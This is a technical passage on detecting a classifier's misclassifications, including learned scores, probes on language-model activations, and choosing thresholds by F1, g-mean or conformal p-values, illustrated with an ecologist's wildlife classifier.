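| Clothing | 82.6% | 30.9% | 83.8% | 21.6% |
| Traffic signs | 77.9% | 41.2% | 76.0% | 8.4% |

On traffic signs, the trained monitor raised about five times as many false alarms. Scholz and colleagues acknowledge that softmax gave the better trade-off, but note that their monitor caught some errors the classifier had made with high confidence. A softmax threshold of 0.9 misses every error with a score above 0.9. Catching these errors matters if a confident error does more harm than an uncertain one, for instance because a car would act on it without checking. In the ecologist's count, however, a misnamed wallaby does the same harm at any confidence.

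### Learning which classes to doubt

The relative-uncertainty score of Dadalto and colleagues uses labelled errors to learn which pairs of classes the classifier confuses. Its only input is the list of softmax probabilities, and it adds up the products of every pair:

score = Σ d_ij p_i p_j, summed over all pairs of different classes i and j.

Each weight d_ij measures how much more the two classes share the probability in wrong predictions than in correct ones. It is

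λ × (average of p_i p_j over errors) − (1 − λ) × (average of p_i p_j over correct predictions),

or zero if this is negative. A final scaling of all the weights does not affect the ranking. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the errors count. The formula gives the weights directly, so there is no network to train. If every weight were 1, the score would be one minus DOCTOR's sum of squares.

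Suppose the average product for wallaby and pademelon is 0.12 among errors and 0.02 among correct predictions, while the averages for wallaby and possum are 0.03 and 0.02. With λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.05 and 0.005. A photograph with probabilities of 0.7 for wallaby and 0.3 for pademelon then scores ten times as high as one with 0.7 for wallaby and 0.3 for possum. Maximum softmax probability and DOCTOR would each give the two photographs the same score.

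Dadalto and colleagues repeated their tuning and evaluation on ten random splits of the test set. The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5% for classifiers with ordinary training.

| Network and dataset | Maximum softmax probability | DOCTOR | Relative uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 32.7% | 21.5% | 18.3% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 25.8% | 14.3% | 14.1% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 45.1% | 41.5% | 41.5% |
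| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 42.9% | 34.9% | 32.7% |

Relative uncertainty missed far fewer errors than softmax, but DOCTOR had already achieved most of that improvement. The comparison with softmax is also uneven, because the researchers tuned the image nudging and other settings of both newer scores on labelled data, while the softmax score had no settings to tune. In a separate test without nudging, DOCTOR missed slightly fewer errors than relative uncertainty in all four cases.

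The learned weights helped most on an ImageNet classifier whose probabilities matched its accuracy poorly. DOCTOR missed 76.0% of the classifier's errors, and relative uncertainty, which uses the learned weights, missed 51.7%. Dadalto and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single fitted number before the softmax step so that the probabilities better match observed accuracy. DOCTOR's miss rate fell to 55.4%, compared with 53.0% for relative uncertainty, so fitting one number gave most of the improvement that had come from the whole table of weights.

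### Where learned scores stand now

Jaeger and colleagues included ConfidNet in a 2022 comparison in which plain softmax scores performed best overall. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked 22 scores on four image datasets and looked for groups of scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. For detecting a classifier's errors on familiar images, the leading groups on a conventional image network contained maximum softmax probability, a related score based on entropy, and learned confidence scores such as ConfidNet's. On a vision transformer, maximum softmax probability and the entropy-based score led. ConfidNet has performed reasonably well in these comparisons, but it doesn't clearly beat a score that needs no extra training.

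Training an error detector seems to help more on harder tasks, which also provide more errors to learn from. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) trained a small network on a held-out 20% of the training set to predict from 512 activations whether the classifier is wrong. They compared its squared error with that of the classifier's own estimate, one minus the maximum softmax probability. As training went on, the small network's advantage hardly changed on CIFAR-10 but grew considerably on CIFAR-100 and on a dataset of 196 car models.

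However, squared error can improve without the ranking improving. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a classifier's average softmax probability was 98.1% but its accuracy was 92.4%. A detector that gave every image a 7.6% chance of error would have a lower squared error than one that gave every image 1.9%, although neither could rank the images. Rabanser and Papernot's detector kept its advantage after temperature scaling, so overconfidence probably doesn't fully explain that advantage. They also found that the detector added little to an average of five separately trained classifiers, even on the car images. Such an ensemble needs no labelled errors for its score, but it takes about five times as much computing.

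Adding information from the activations does not always help. In a single training run on one dataset, *ShiftGuard*'s combination of a distance score with softmax confidence and entropy detected errors less well than confidence alone. One explanation, from Shin and Kim's *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), is that most distance scores measure how well the classes are separated, which softmax confidence already reflects. Their detector removes the main directions in which the activations vary, then measures how unusual the remainder is for the predicted class. It adds this measure to the softmax score, using one weight tuned on validation data. Tuning one weight requires far fewer labelled errors than training a new network, and setting the weight to zero restores the original score.

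### Probes on language models

A program can often grade a language model's answers by comparing them with an answer key or running the code the model wrote, so labelled errors are much more plentiful than for image classifiers. A model that gets 40% of 10,000 quiz questions wrong produces 4,000 labelled errors in one run.

Researchers use these answers to train probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Most are logistic regressions with one coefficient for each value in the activation vector. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical method. It pairs each question with one correct and one wrong answer and records every layer's activations at the end of the text. It then fits a separate probe for each layer and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set.

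Half of the examples are wrong by design, so a monitor trained on them would need the correction for resampling. If the model in use errs on 10% of questions, a fitted probability of 50% means 10%. The correction would not be enough, because the recipe includes a correct answer even for questions that the model gets wrong, and takes a wrong answer from the remaining choices when the model never produced one. Such examples are suitable for studying what a model knows, as *LUMOS* does, but a monitor should learn from answers that the model actually gives.

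Probes can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones well when the test questions resemble the training questions. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.867 for a probe based on how widely parts of the model spread their attention over the text. A plain logistic regression on the activations reached 0.868. More flexible classifiers did no better than logistic regression, and results changed little with a fifth of the training data.

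Semantic entropy is the main alternative that doesn't need error labels. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the attention probe had an AUROC of 0.879 with the model Llama-3.1-8B, against a published 0.828 for semantic entropy. The figures come from different papers with different set-ups, as *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* acknowledges, so the five-point gap is only suggestive. The probe has a clear practical advantage because it needs one answer rather than several.

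The choice of label-free comparison can make a probe look better than it is. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses three comparisons for medical questions: the average entropy of the generated words, agreement with three further samples, and the probability that the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether an answer is true. With three samples, agreement can take only four values, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. A probe might beat it only because the probe's scale is finer. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses the probability that the model gives to each answer option as its main comparison, and the answer in its subtitle is "Mostly Not".

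Other probes predict success before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested one on 444 programming problems, using the activations at the end of the problem statement. It predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an average AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits, while the length of the problem statement alone gave 0.657. The study used one attempt per problem, so no problem could appear in both training and test data. The splits all reuse the same 444 problems, so the reported spread of 0.008 understates the uncertainty about new problems.

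A probe of this kind gives the same score to every attempt at a problem. It can pick out hard problems but not the bad answers to a given problem, and AUROC does not distinguish between these two abilities. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time on half of its problems and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that only identifies which half a problem belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.90. Its scores would help in deciding which problems to send to a person, but not in choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

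Probes can transfer to some tasks they weren't trained on. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained question-only probes on general trivia for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted correctness on other kinds of knowledge questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. But *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* cites a 2025 finding that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, and fail between very different ones. A probe trained on trivia therefore shouldn't be trusted on code without some graded code.

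### A better ranking is not yet a better threshold

Nearly all of these results measure ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, as do the averages over all thresholds that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use. The ConfidNet researchers say they focus on "relative metrics" and not on choosing a threshold. Even a miss rate at 5% false alarms, as in the table for relative uncertainty, uses a threshold set from the test scores, so it does not show that a threshold chosen beforehand would have given 5% false alarms.

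A monitor's score can get better at separating errors from correct predictions while its threshold is still badly set. In the running example, the improved score, which moves the mean of the errors from 2 to 3, raises AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98. With a good threshold, its cost is only 91 per 1,000 predictions. But if the ecologist trained the new score on equal numbers of right and wrong predictions and applied the 1 in 11 rule without correcting for that, the monitor would catch 99% of the errors and reject 23% of the correct predictions. Its cost would then be 226, higher than the 213 for the old score with its best threshold.

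The opposite kind of method corrects the probabilities without changing the order of the predictions. Rabanser and Papernot show that if a correction always turns a higher score into a higher probability, the monitor accepts the same predictions as before whenever it accepts the same number. The ecologist can still use such a correction to find which score corresponds to a probability of 1 in 11. Sorting scores into a few bins can make the ranking worse, because predictions in the same bin become tied.

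Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only when there are two classes, although *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) both state that it leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose one photograph's raw outputs for the second and third classes are 1 and 10 below the top output, and for another photograph both are 1.8 below. Their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.73 and 0.75. Dividing the raw outputs by 2 first changes these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.55, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot found the effect on ranking to be small in practice.

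Granese and colleagues call choosing the threshold the most important remaining obstacle for DOCTOR, because it requires labelled validation data that may be too expensive to collect. Detectors that learn from errors need even more labelled data, since the errors used to train the score cannot also be used to set its threshold. The code probe had 2,560 coefficients and at most 444 training examples. A linear probe with so many more coefficients than examples can usually separate its training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a threshold set on those examples would appear to catch every error with no false alarms. With only 60 labelled errors, the ecologist would do better to keep the softmax score and use all of them to set the threshold.

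## Choosing the cut-off on a mixed validation set

The simplest way for the ecologist to set a threshold from 60 errors and 940 correct predictions is to try every possible cut-off on them. Dang and colleagues tested this search on image classifiers and credit the procedure to a 2001 paper by Arampatzis and van Hameran. The search needs labelled data that the classifier did not train on (a validation set), including both examples it gets right and examples it gets wrong.

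1. Score every prediction in the validation set.
2. Sort the scores.
3. At each distinct score, count the errors that a cut-off there would catch and the false alarms it would raise.
4. Turn the counts into a single number, the objective, and keep the cut-off where it is highest.

The ecologist then measures the false alarm rate and miss rate at that cut-off on separate labelled data. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) applies much the same procedure to a weld-quality classifier. It chooses the cut-off that best separates correct from incorrect validation predictions, then uses it on test data.

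Dang and colleagues used two objectives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2 × errors caught / (2 × errors caught + false alarms + errors missed).

The g-mean is the geometric mean of recall and specificity, √(recall × specificity). Some papers define it differently. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) uses precision in place of specificity, which makes the g-mean behave much more like F1.

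Suppose a small validation set has ten correct predictions, with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and four errors, with scores 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. The last two columns of the table show F1 when each correct prediction appears ten times and when each error appears ten times, respectively.

| Cut-off | Errors caught | False alarms | F1 | g-mean | F1, ten times the correct predictions | F1, ten times the errors |
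|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

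On the original 14 predictions, both objectives give a cut-off of 0.7. Any cut-off above 0.6 and up to 0.7 gives the same counts, so the ecologist might use 0.65 to leave some room on either side.

The F1 of 0.75 is the best of nine values calculated on the same data, so it is probably too high for new predictions. The cut-off is also fragile because there are so few errors. If one of the two errors at 0.7 had scored 0.55, the cut-off would have been 0.55 under both objectives. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) uses constructed data to illustrate the general point that choosing a threshold on validation data does not guarantee exactly the same performance on test data.

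The problem can nearly disappear when there are thousands of errors. In *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions*, Ebmeier, Ludwig and colleagues (2025) scored about 25,500 days of operation of home solar heating systems, of which 4,265 were faulty. When they chose the threshold on some of the days and applied it to the rest, F1 was about the same as when they chose it on all the days. But they split the data by day, so days from the same long-running fault could be in both sets, which makes this check easier to pass.

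### Why F1 moves and g-mean doesn't

The cut-off with the best F1 rises from 0.7 to 0.9 with ten times as many correct predictions, and falls to 0.4 with ten times as many errors. The cut-off with the best g-mean stays at 0.7 in both cases because recall depends only on the errors and specificity only on the correct predictions, and copying either group doesn't change its rate.

The monitor has not changed in any of this, and neither has the way its scores are distributed within each group. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) writes F1 in a form that shows where the share of errors comes in:

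F1 = 2πR / [π(1 + R) + (1 − π)q],

where R is recall, q is the false alarm rate and π is the share of errors in the validation set. The paper also proves that no rule has a higher F1 than the best cut-off on the likelihood ratio. When that ratio rises with the score, a search over single cut-offs therefore misses nothing.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out which predictions the best cut-off rejects. They are the ones whose odds of being wrong are at least

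J = errors caught / (errors caught + errors missed + false alarms),

with the counts taken at the best cut-off. If the monitor's scores are reliable probabilities of error, this means that the best cut-off is half of the best F1. Whether the monitor rejects a given photograph therefore depends on the other photographs in the validation set, even if everyone agrees on the chance that this one is wrong.

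The two bell curves used earlier, N(0,1) for correct predictions and N(2,1) for errors, show how far the cut-off can move.

| Objective | Share of errors | Best cut-off | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 5% | 1.95 | 2.6% | 48% |
| F1 | 33% | 1.12 | 13% | 19% |
| F1 | 50% | 0.84 | 20% | 12% |
| F1 | 90% | −0.14 | 55% | 2% |
| g-mean | any | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |

Both objectives imply a judgement about how bad a miss is. With 5% errors, maximising F1 amounts to counting a miss as about three false alarms, and maximising g-mean to counting it as 19. An ecologist who thinks a miss is as bad as ten false alarms should instead use the cost rule, which puts the cut-off at 1.32.

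If the ecologist wants to use F1, the share of errors in the formula should be the share expected in practice, regardless of what the validation set contains. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of methods for controlling language models, uses a "calibrated F1" that combines the recall and false alarm rate calculated from the data with a chosen value of π. In the small example, setting π to 4 in 14 would keep the cut-off at 0.7 no matter how many copies the ecologist made.

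Other researchers drop F1. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) rejects it because it changes with the share of harmful cases, and reports recall with the false alarm rate kept below 10%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which is about language models that grade other models' answers, recommends the plain average of recall and specificity. In the small example, this average is also highest at a cut-off of 0.7, and copying predictions does not change it either.

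### An experiment with four validation sets

Dang and colleagues studied what to put in the validation set when nobody knows what will go wrong in use. They used the same three image datasets as Guérin and colleagues' test of a perfect detector, again with two networks for each. They gave each of the six networks four monitors, for a total of 24: maximum softmax probability, Mahalanobis distance, Outside-the-Box with three boxes, and the energy score, which combines all of the network's raw outputs into one number.

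They paired each monitor with each of nine threats, which were sets of images likely to cause errors. As in the earlier test, three sets contained new classes, three contained altered images and three contained attacked images. The threat in each pair was the target, which the monitor would face in the final test. The other eight were available as generic examples of threats.

The researchers split the ordinary test images and the target threat in half at random. One half of each formed the final test set, which was the same for all four ways of choosing the threshold. The validation sets contained:

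| Validation set | Ordinary images | Target threat | Eight other threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data alone | Yes | No | No |
| With the expected threat | Yes | Yes | No |
| With other threats | Yes | No | Yes |
| With both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Combining 24 monitors, nine threats and four validation sets gave 864 runs. Dang and colleagues first set the thresholds by maximising F1, a common choice. In 116 runs (13%), the threshold was so low that the monitor rejected every prediction in the test set.

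A monitor that rejects everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of errors, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This is 0.15 when 8% of predictions are errors, 0.70 at 54% and 0.95 at 90%. Adding threats to the validation set quickly raises the share of errors. A CIFAR-10 classifier with an 8% error rate reaches 54% when the researchers add an equal number of images from new classes, because every prediction on those images is wrong.

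The formula also shows what a monitor must do to beat this. Suppose it rejects everything and then starts to accept the least suspect predictions. F1 rises only if

share of all errors accepted < (1 − π) × share of all correct predictions accepted.

If 90% of the predictions in the validation set are errors, a monitor that accepts half of the correct predictions must miss fewer than 5% of the errors to get a higher F1 than rejecting everything. If 8% are errors, it can miss up to 46% of them. So when the validation set is mostly errors, choosing the threshold by F1 can produce a useless one that rejects everything, even if the monitor's score is fairly good.

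The small example comes close to this. With ten times as many errors, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.89, higher than the 0.85 at the original cut-off of 0.7. Only the cut-offs from 0.2 to 0.4 do better, because no error scores below 0.4. If the error at 0.4 and its copies had scored 0.1 instead, F1 would be highest when the monitor rejected everything. The g-mean would still be highest at 0.7, since a monitor that accepts no correct predictions has a g-mean of zero.

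If a score carries no information, the cut-off with the best F1 flags every case, whatever the share of errors. Lipton and colleagues prove this and describe a case study in which a program assigned 26,853 subject headings to biomedical articles. If the program lost the features it needed to recognise a rare heading, the cut-off with the best F1 would attach that heading to articles all the time.

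Dang and colleagues attribute the 116 failures to the imbalance between errors and correct predictions. Most of these failures probably came from the validation sets that included the eight other threats, where errors were most common. Their later results fit this explanation, because balancing the two groups in those sets made the monitors reject less.

### Oversampling as a repair

They tried two remedies. The first replaced F1 with g-mean. The second kept F1 but oversampled, copying predictions from the smaller group until there were between 0.4 and 0.6 errors for every correct prediction. Each gave 216 results per validation set, or 1,728 altogether.

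For F1, oversampling resets π to about one third. In the bell-curve example, this lowers the cut-off from 1.95, where the monitor misses 48% of the errors, to 1.12, where it misses 19%. If the validation set starts with 90% errors, oversampling raises the cut-off from −0.14 to 1.12.

An appendix compares F1 with and without oversampling, and the benefit depends on the validation set. With the two sets that included other threats, oversampling improved both F1 and g-mean on the test data. With ordinary data alone, it raised recall and lowered precision but made no significant difference to F1 or g-mean. With the expected threat, it lowered F1. This makes sense because that validation set already had the same mix of images as the test set, so F1 without oversampling was the right quantity to maximise, and adding copies of images changed the mix.

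Of the two remedies, oversampled F1 had higher recall with all four validation sets, and g-mean had higher precision and specificity. Dang and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on whether the user cares more about missed errors or needless rejections. With ordinary data alone, however, g-mean gave better results even when measured by F1.

The bell curves suggest that the difference in recall comes partly from weak scores. When the errors have a mean of 2, oversampled F1 gives a slightly higher miss rate than g-mean (19% against 16%). When their mean is only 1, it gives a lower one (26% against 31%), because maximising F1 moves the cut-off towards rejecting everything as the score gets worse.

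### Which validation set worked best

The validation set with the expected threat ranked first under every objective. This is unsurprising because it came from the same images as the test set. Dang and colleagues treat this result mainly as a warning about earlier research. Many studies tune their monitors on half of the threat data and test on the other half, which assumes knowledge that users of a real monitor would rarely have. Engineers who did have examples of a threat would normally train the classifier on them.

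Adding the eight other threats to the validation set did not help, and it made the results worse when the set already contained the expected threat. With the other threats present, including the expected threat made no significant difference, presumably because its images were a small part of the total.

The result was less clear when the researchers had no examples of the expected threat. Adding other threats to the ordinary validation data improved results when they chose the threshold by oversampled F1, but worsened them when they chose it by g-mean. Dang and colleagues therefore compared the better option for each criterion, which was ordinary data alone for g-mean and ordinary data plus other threats for oversampled F1. On the test set, choosing by g-mean on ordinary data gave a higher g-mean (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), and F1 did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). They recommend this method for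 anyone who does not know which threats to expect.

The g-mean result is weak support for this advice, because only one side of the comparison had been maximising g-mean. The tie on F1 is more persuasive, because there is little reason to collect eight additional sets of images if they bring no improvement. The very small p-values also call for some caution, since the 216 cases share only six classifiers.

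The Mahalanobis monitor on a CIFAR-10 classifier attacked with FGSM shows how large the differences can be. FGSM changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. Dang and colleagues picked this case because the results differed more between validation sets than in any other case with an AUROC above 0.8.

| Objective | Validation set | False alarm rate | Miss rate | F1 | g-mean |
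|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampled F1 | Ordinary data alone | 45% | 3% | 0.587 | 0.730 |
| Oversampled F1 | With the expected threat | 32% | 9% | 0.636 | 0.787 |
| Oversampled F1 | With other threats | 35% | 6% | 0.629 | 0.780 |
| g-mean | Ordinary data alone | 32% | 9% | 0.636 | 0.787 |
| g-mean | With the expected threat | 29% | 12% | 0.643 | 0.791 |
| g-mean | With other threats | 16% | 39% | 0.589 | 0.719 |

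When g-mean was the objective, knowing the threat in advance improved it by only 0.004. Dang and colleagues say that ordinary data did particularly well here, probably because the attacked images look so much like the originals. Adding the other threats lowered g-mean by much more than 0.004, and the miss rate rose to 39%.

They attribute the damage to the spread of the scores. Some of the brightened or blurred images look nothing like the training data, yet the classifier gets them right, so the validation set contains correct predictions with very high scores. The g-mean search raises the cut-off to accept these predictions. Some attacks are almost invisible and produce errors with very low scores, so the F1 search lowers the cut-off to catch these errors. Neither group has much to do with the threat the monitor will face.

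*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports a similar problem with detectors of unfamiliar inputs, whose performance varied considerably with the choice of tuning dataset. Dang and colleagues suggest that a narrower group of threats, close to the expected one, might work better than an arbitrary pool, but they did not test this.

### Ordinary data is not the same as correct data

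Dang and colleagues recommend two-sided calibration, using correct predictions and everyday errors but no errors from special threats. Their advice to use only ordinary data does not support normal-only calibration, because the ordinary validation set consists of labelled test images, some of which the classifier gets wrong. At the reported accuracies, half of the CIFAR-10 test set contains about 350 to 400 errors, and half of the CIFAR-100 test set contains about 1,350. The g-mean search needs these errors to calculate recall.

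The paper comes closest to testing normal-only calibration in an appendix, which compares the g-mean threshold with the customary one that accepts 95% of correct predictions. With the ordinary validation set, the 95% rule did worse on F1 (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁶), g-mean (p = 3 × 10⁻²¹) and recall, but better on precision and specificity. The results against oversampled F1 were similar.

Much of this reflects a different balance between misses and false alarms, since both thresholds apply to the same score. In the bell-curve example, the 95% rule gives 5% false alarms and 36% misses, while g-mean gives 16% of each. Each threshold scores better on the measure it was chosen for, g-mean for the g-mean threshold and specificity for the 95% rule, as Dang and colleagues acknowledge.

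The F1 result depends on how common errors are in the test set, although it seems more neutral because neither rule maximises F1. On the bell curves with 5% errors, the 95% rule has an F1 of 0.49 and the g-mean threshold has 0.35. With 50% errors, the figures are 0.76 and 0.84, and the order changes at about 23%. Each of Dang and colleagues' test sets included half of a threat set, so errors were far more common there than they would be among the ecologist's photographs, where the 95% rule might well have the higher F1.

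The comparison also changes both the share of correct predictions accepted and whether the rule uses errors to set the cut-off. On these bell curves, a rule that accepted 84% of correct predictions would give the same cut-off as g-mean without using any errors. The experiment therefore shows that 95% was a poor choice for these objectives and test sets, but not that a different fixed percentage would have failed.

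A fixed percentage cannot adjust to the quality of the score. The g-mean threshold raises false alarms on 31% of correct predictions if the errors have a mean of 1, 16% if the mean is 2, and 7% if it is 3. The ecologist can learn which case applies only from labelled errors. The g-mean threshold's adjustment may still be unwelcome, because it gives the ecologist the most needless work when the monitor is least useful.

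### Comparisons since 2024

Dang and colleagues' experiment still seems to be the most thorough of its kind. Dario and colleagues (2026), who include three of the same four researchers, did not repeat it for their runway detector. They chose the detector's confidence cut-off by F1, but built its box monitor from correct detections alone. The detector made a mistake on 20% of ordinary test images. The box monitor caught about a fifth of these mistakes and rejected 8% of the images that the detector got right. Adding two other monitors, which check the flight position and the appearance of the image, raised the share of mistakes caught to almost half, but the system then rejected 39% of the images that the detector got right.

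Studies of anomaly detection offer more direct comparisons, and the advantage of using labels is sometimes tiny. Ebmeier and colleagues tried thresholds at the 95th and 99th percentiles of scores from fault-free days. For a simple statistical detector based on principal component analysis, F1 was 0.75 with either percentile, and the best threshold they could find with the test labels gave 0.76. But when they averaged F1 across individual heating systems, the 95th percentile gave 0.42 and the 99th gave 0.33, and the fault-free data alone could not show which percentile was better.

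*ContraLog* (2026), a detector of anomalies in computer logs, uses the customary 95th percentile of normal scores as the cut-off for all three of its datasets. A later check against the test labels showed that F1 would have been highest at percentiles of 96.1, 96.7 and 97.9. These are all close to 95, but moving from 95 to 97.9 would more than halve the false alarms on data like the normal training logs.

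Neither F1 nor g-mean can show whether using a monitor is better than using none, whatever the validation set. A monitor that rejects nothing scores zero on both, so the search will always choose some monitor over none, even when its interruptions do more harm than the errors it catches. *RESCUE* (2026) found this kind of mismatch between scores and consequences in monitors that stop a robot when it seems about to fail. The monitors passed 61 of 75 tests of detection and timing, but none of the 15 tests that compared the harm from using them with the harm from never intervening.

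A hybrid search prevents F1 from choosing a cut-off that rejects everything. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026), a study of a research reactor, considered only cut-offs between the 90th and 99th percentiles of normal scores, then used labelled anomalies to pick the one with the best F1. Because the lowest cut-off was the 90th percentile, the false alarm rate on the validation set could not exceed about 10%. In the small example, a 10% limit on false alarms would keep the cut-off at 0.7 even with ten times as many errors. With ten times as many correct predictions, however, F1 would still raise the cut-off to 0.9, where the monitor misses three out of four errors.

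## Limiting false alarms with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that limits false alarms to 10% on a validation set may produce a higher rate on new photographs, especially if the validation set contains few correct predictions. Conformal inference is a family of methods that turn such a limit into a guarantee by ranking each new score among old ones. These methods work with any score and assume nothing about the shape of the scores' distribution.

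### Ranking a new score

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the standard method for detecting outliers, which are inputs from a different distribution than a reference set of normal examples. The user keeps n normal examples out of training and scores them. A new input with score s then gets the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of normal scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

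The monitor rejects the input if p is at most α, the false alarm rate that the user will tolerate.

Suppose there are 99 normal examples and α is 5%. If the new input is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Its p-value is 0.05 or less only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. The threshold is therefore the fifth highest of the 99 normal scores.

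This argument requires the 100 examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Photographs from the dry season probably aren't exchangeable with a new one from the wet season, and neither are training images with a new image.

The added 1 in the formula counts the new input itself. It makes little difference with 940 normal examples, where the threshold is the 47th highest score, just as in the simple method that accepts 95% of correct predictions. But with ten normal examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 9%, so a monitor with a 5% limit could never reject an input. A 5% limit requires at least 19 normal examples, so an ecologist who wants a separate 5% limit for each species needs at least 19 of each.

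### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the reference sets the ecologist might have collected. About 44% of sets of 99 normal examples give a threshold so low that the false alarm rate is above 5%, and one in twenty leads to a rate above 9%. With 940 normal examples, one set in twenty leads to a rate above 6.2%.

Bates and colleagues point out that a guarantee averaged over possible reference sets may not satisfy someone who has only one. They therefore construct p-values with a stronger guarantee, which holds for all but a chosen share of reference sets, such as 5%. For a single threshold, an exact binomial calculation is enough. With 99 normal examples, the ecologist would use the second highest score instead of the fifth, which lowers the average false alarm rate to 2%. With 940, the threshold would be the 36th highest score instead of the 47th, which raises the miss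 rate from 36% to 41% on the bell curves used earlier, N(0,1) for correct predictions and N(2,1) for errors.

The bound that Bates and colleagues derive holds for every threshold at once, so in two-sided calibration the ecologist can choose a threshold by looking at labelled errors and still have a valid upper limit on its false alarm rate. A bound calculated for only one threshold would not allow that choice.

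Some bounds are much looser than necessary. *When Does Score Fusion Help?*, a study of anomalies in camera and lidar data, uses Hoeffding's inequality with 1,800 normal cases and a 5% limit on false alarms. The standard margin would be 2.9 percentage points, so the threshold could flag at most about 2.1% of those cases. The binomial calculation would allow 4.2% with the same confidence.

These guarantees limit the overall rate of false alarms, not the rate for each kind of input. If a fifth of the correct predictions are pademelons, the monitor could reject 17% of those and 2% of the rest and still average 5%. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives the usual remedy, which is to rank an example only among reference examples of the same class. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) proves that p-values of this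 kind remain valid given the true labels. A monitor has access only to the predicted class, but when a prediction is correct, that is also the true class. The ecologist can therefore limit false alarms for wallabies by ranking each "wallaby" prediction among correctly identified wallabies, and can do the same for every other species.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the miss rate. And a p-value is not the probability that a prediction is correct. For the bell curves, where 5% of predictions are errors, a photograph with a p-value of 0.03 has a 23% chance of being misclassified. That chance would fall to 3% if only 0.5% of predictions were errors.

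### Correct predictions as the reference set

Most of this research tests whether an input is unfamiliar. To detect misclassifications, the ecologist has to define "normal" as "correctly predicted" and build the reference set from held-out photographs that the classifier labels correctly. A wallaby photographed in heavy rain then counts as normal if the classifier names it correctly, while a possum mistaken for a wallaby counts as an outlier even in ordinary light.

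The guarantee still holds after this change. If the old and new photographs are exchangeable and the classifier stays fixed, the photographs it classifies correctly are also exchangeable, so the monitor will reject at most 5% of new correct predictions on average. The ecologist must include all the correct predictions in the sample, not just the clear ones.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* describes a hospital system that comes close to this definition. Its model makes no sepsis prediction for a patient whose data do not resemble its reference examples. The researchers chose those examples partly because the model's prediction errors on them were small, and they picked the cut-offs that gave the best F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight. But the examples came from the training data, so new patients may not be exchangeable with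 them, and the 5% argument does not clearly apply.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) limits the errors among accepted predictions instead of the false alarms. Its method calculates a p-value for every possible label and keeps the labels that the test does not reject. With two classes, the classifier makes a prediction only when exactly one label is left. If the set omits the true label at most 1% of the time, and 80% of inputs have a single label left, then at most 1.25% of the accepted predictions are wrong on average. The method's reference set contains all labelled examples, including those that the classifier gets wrong.

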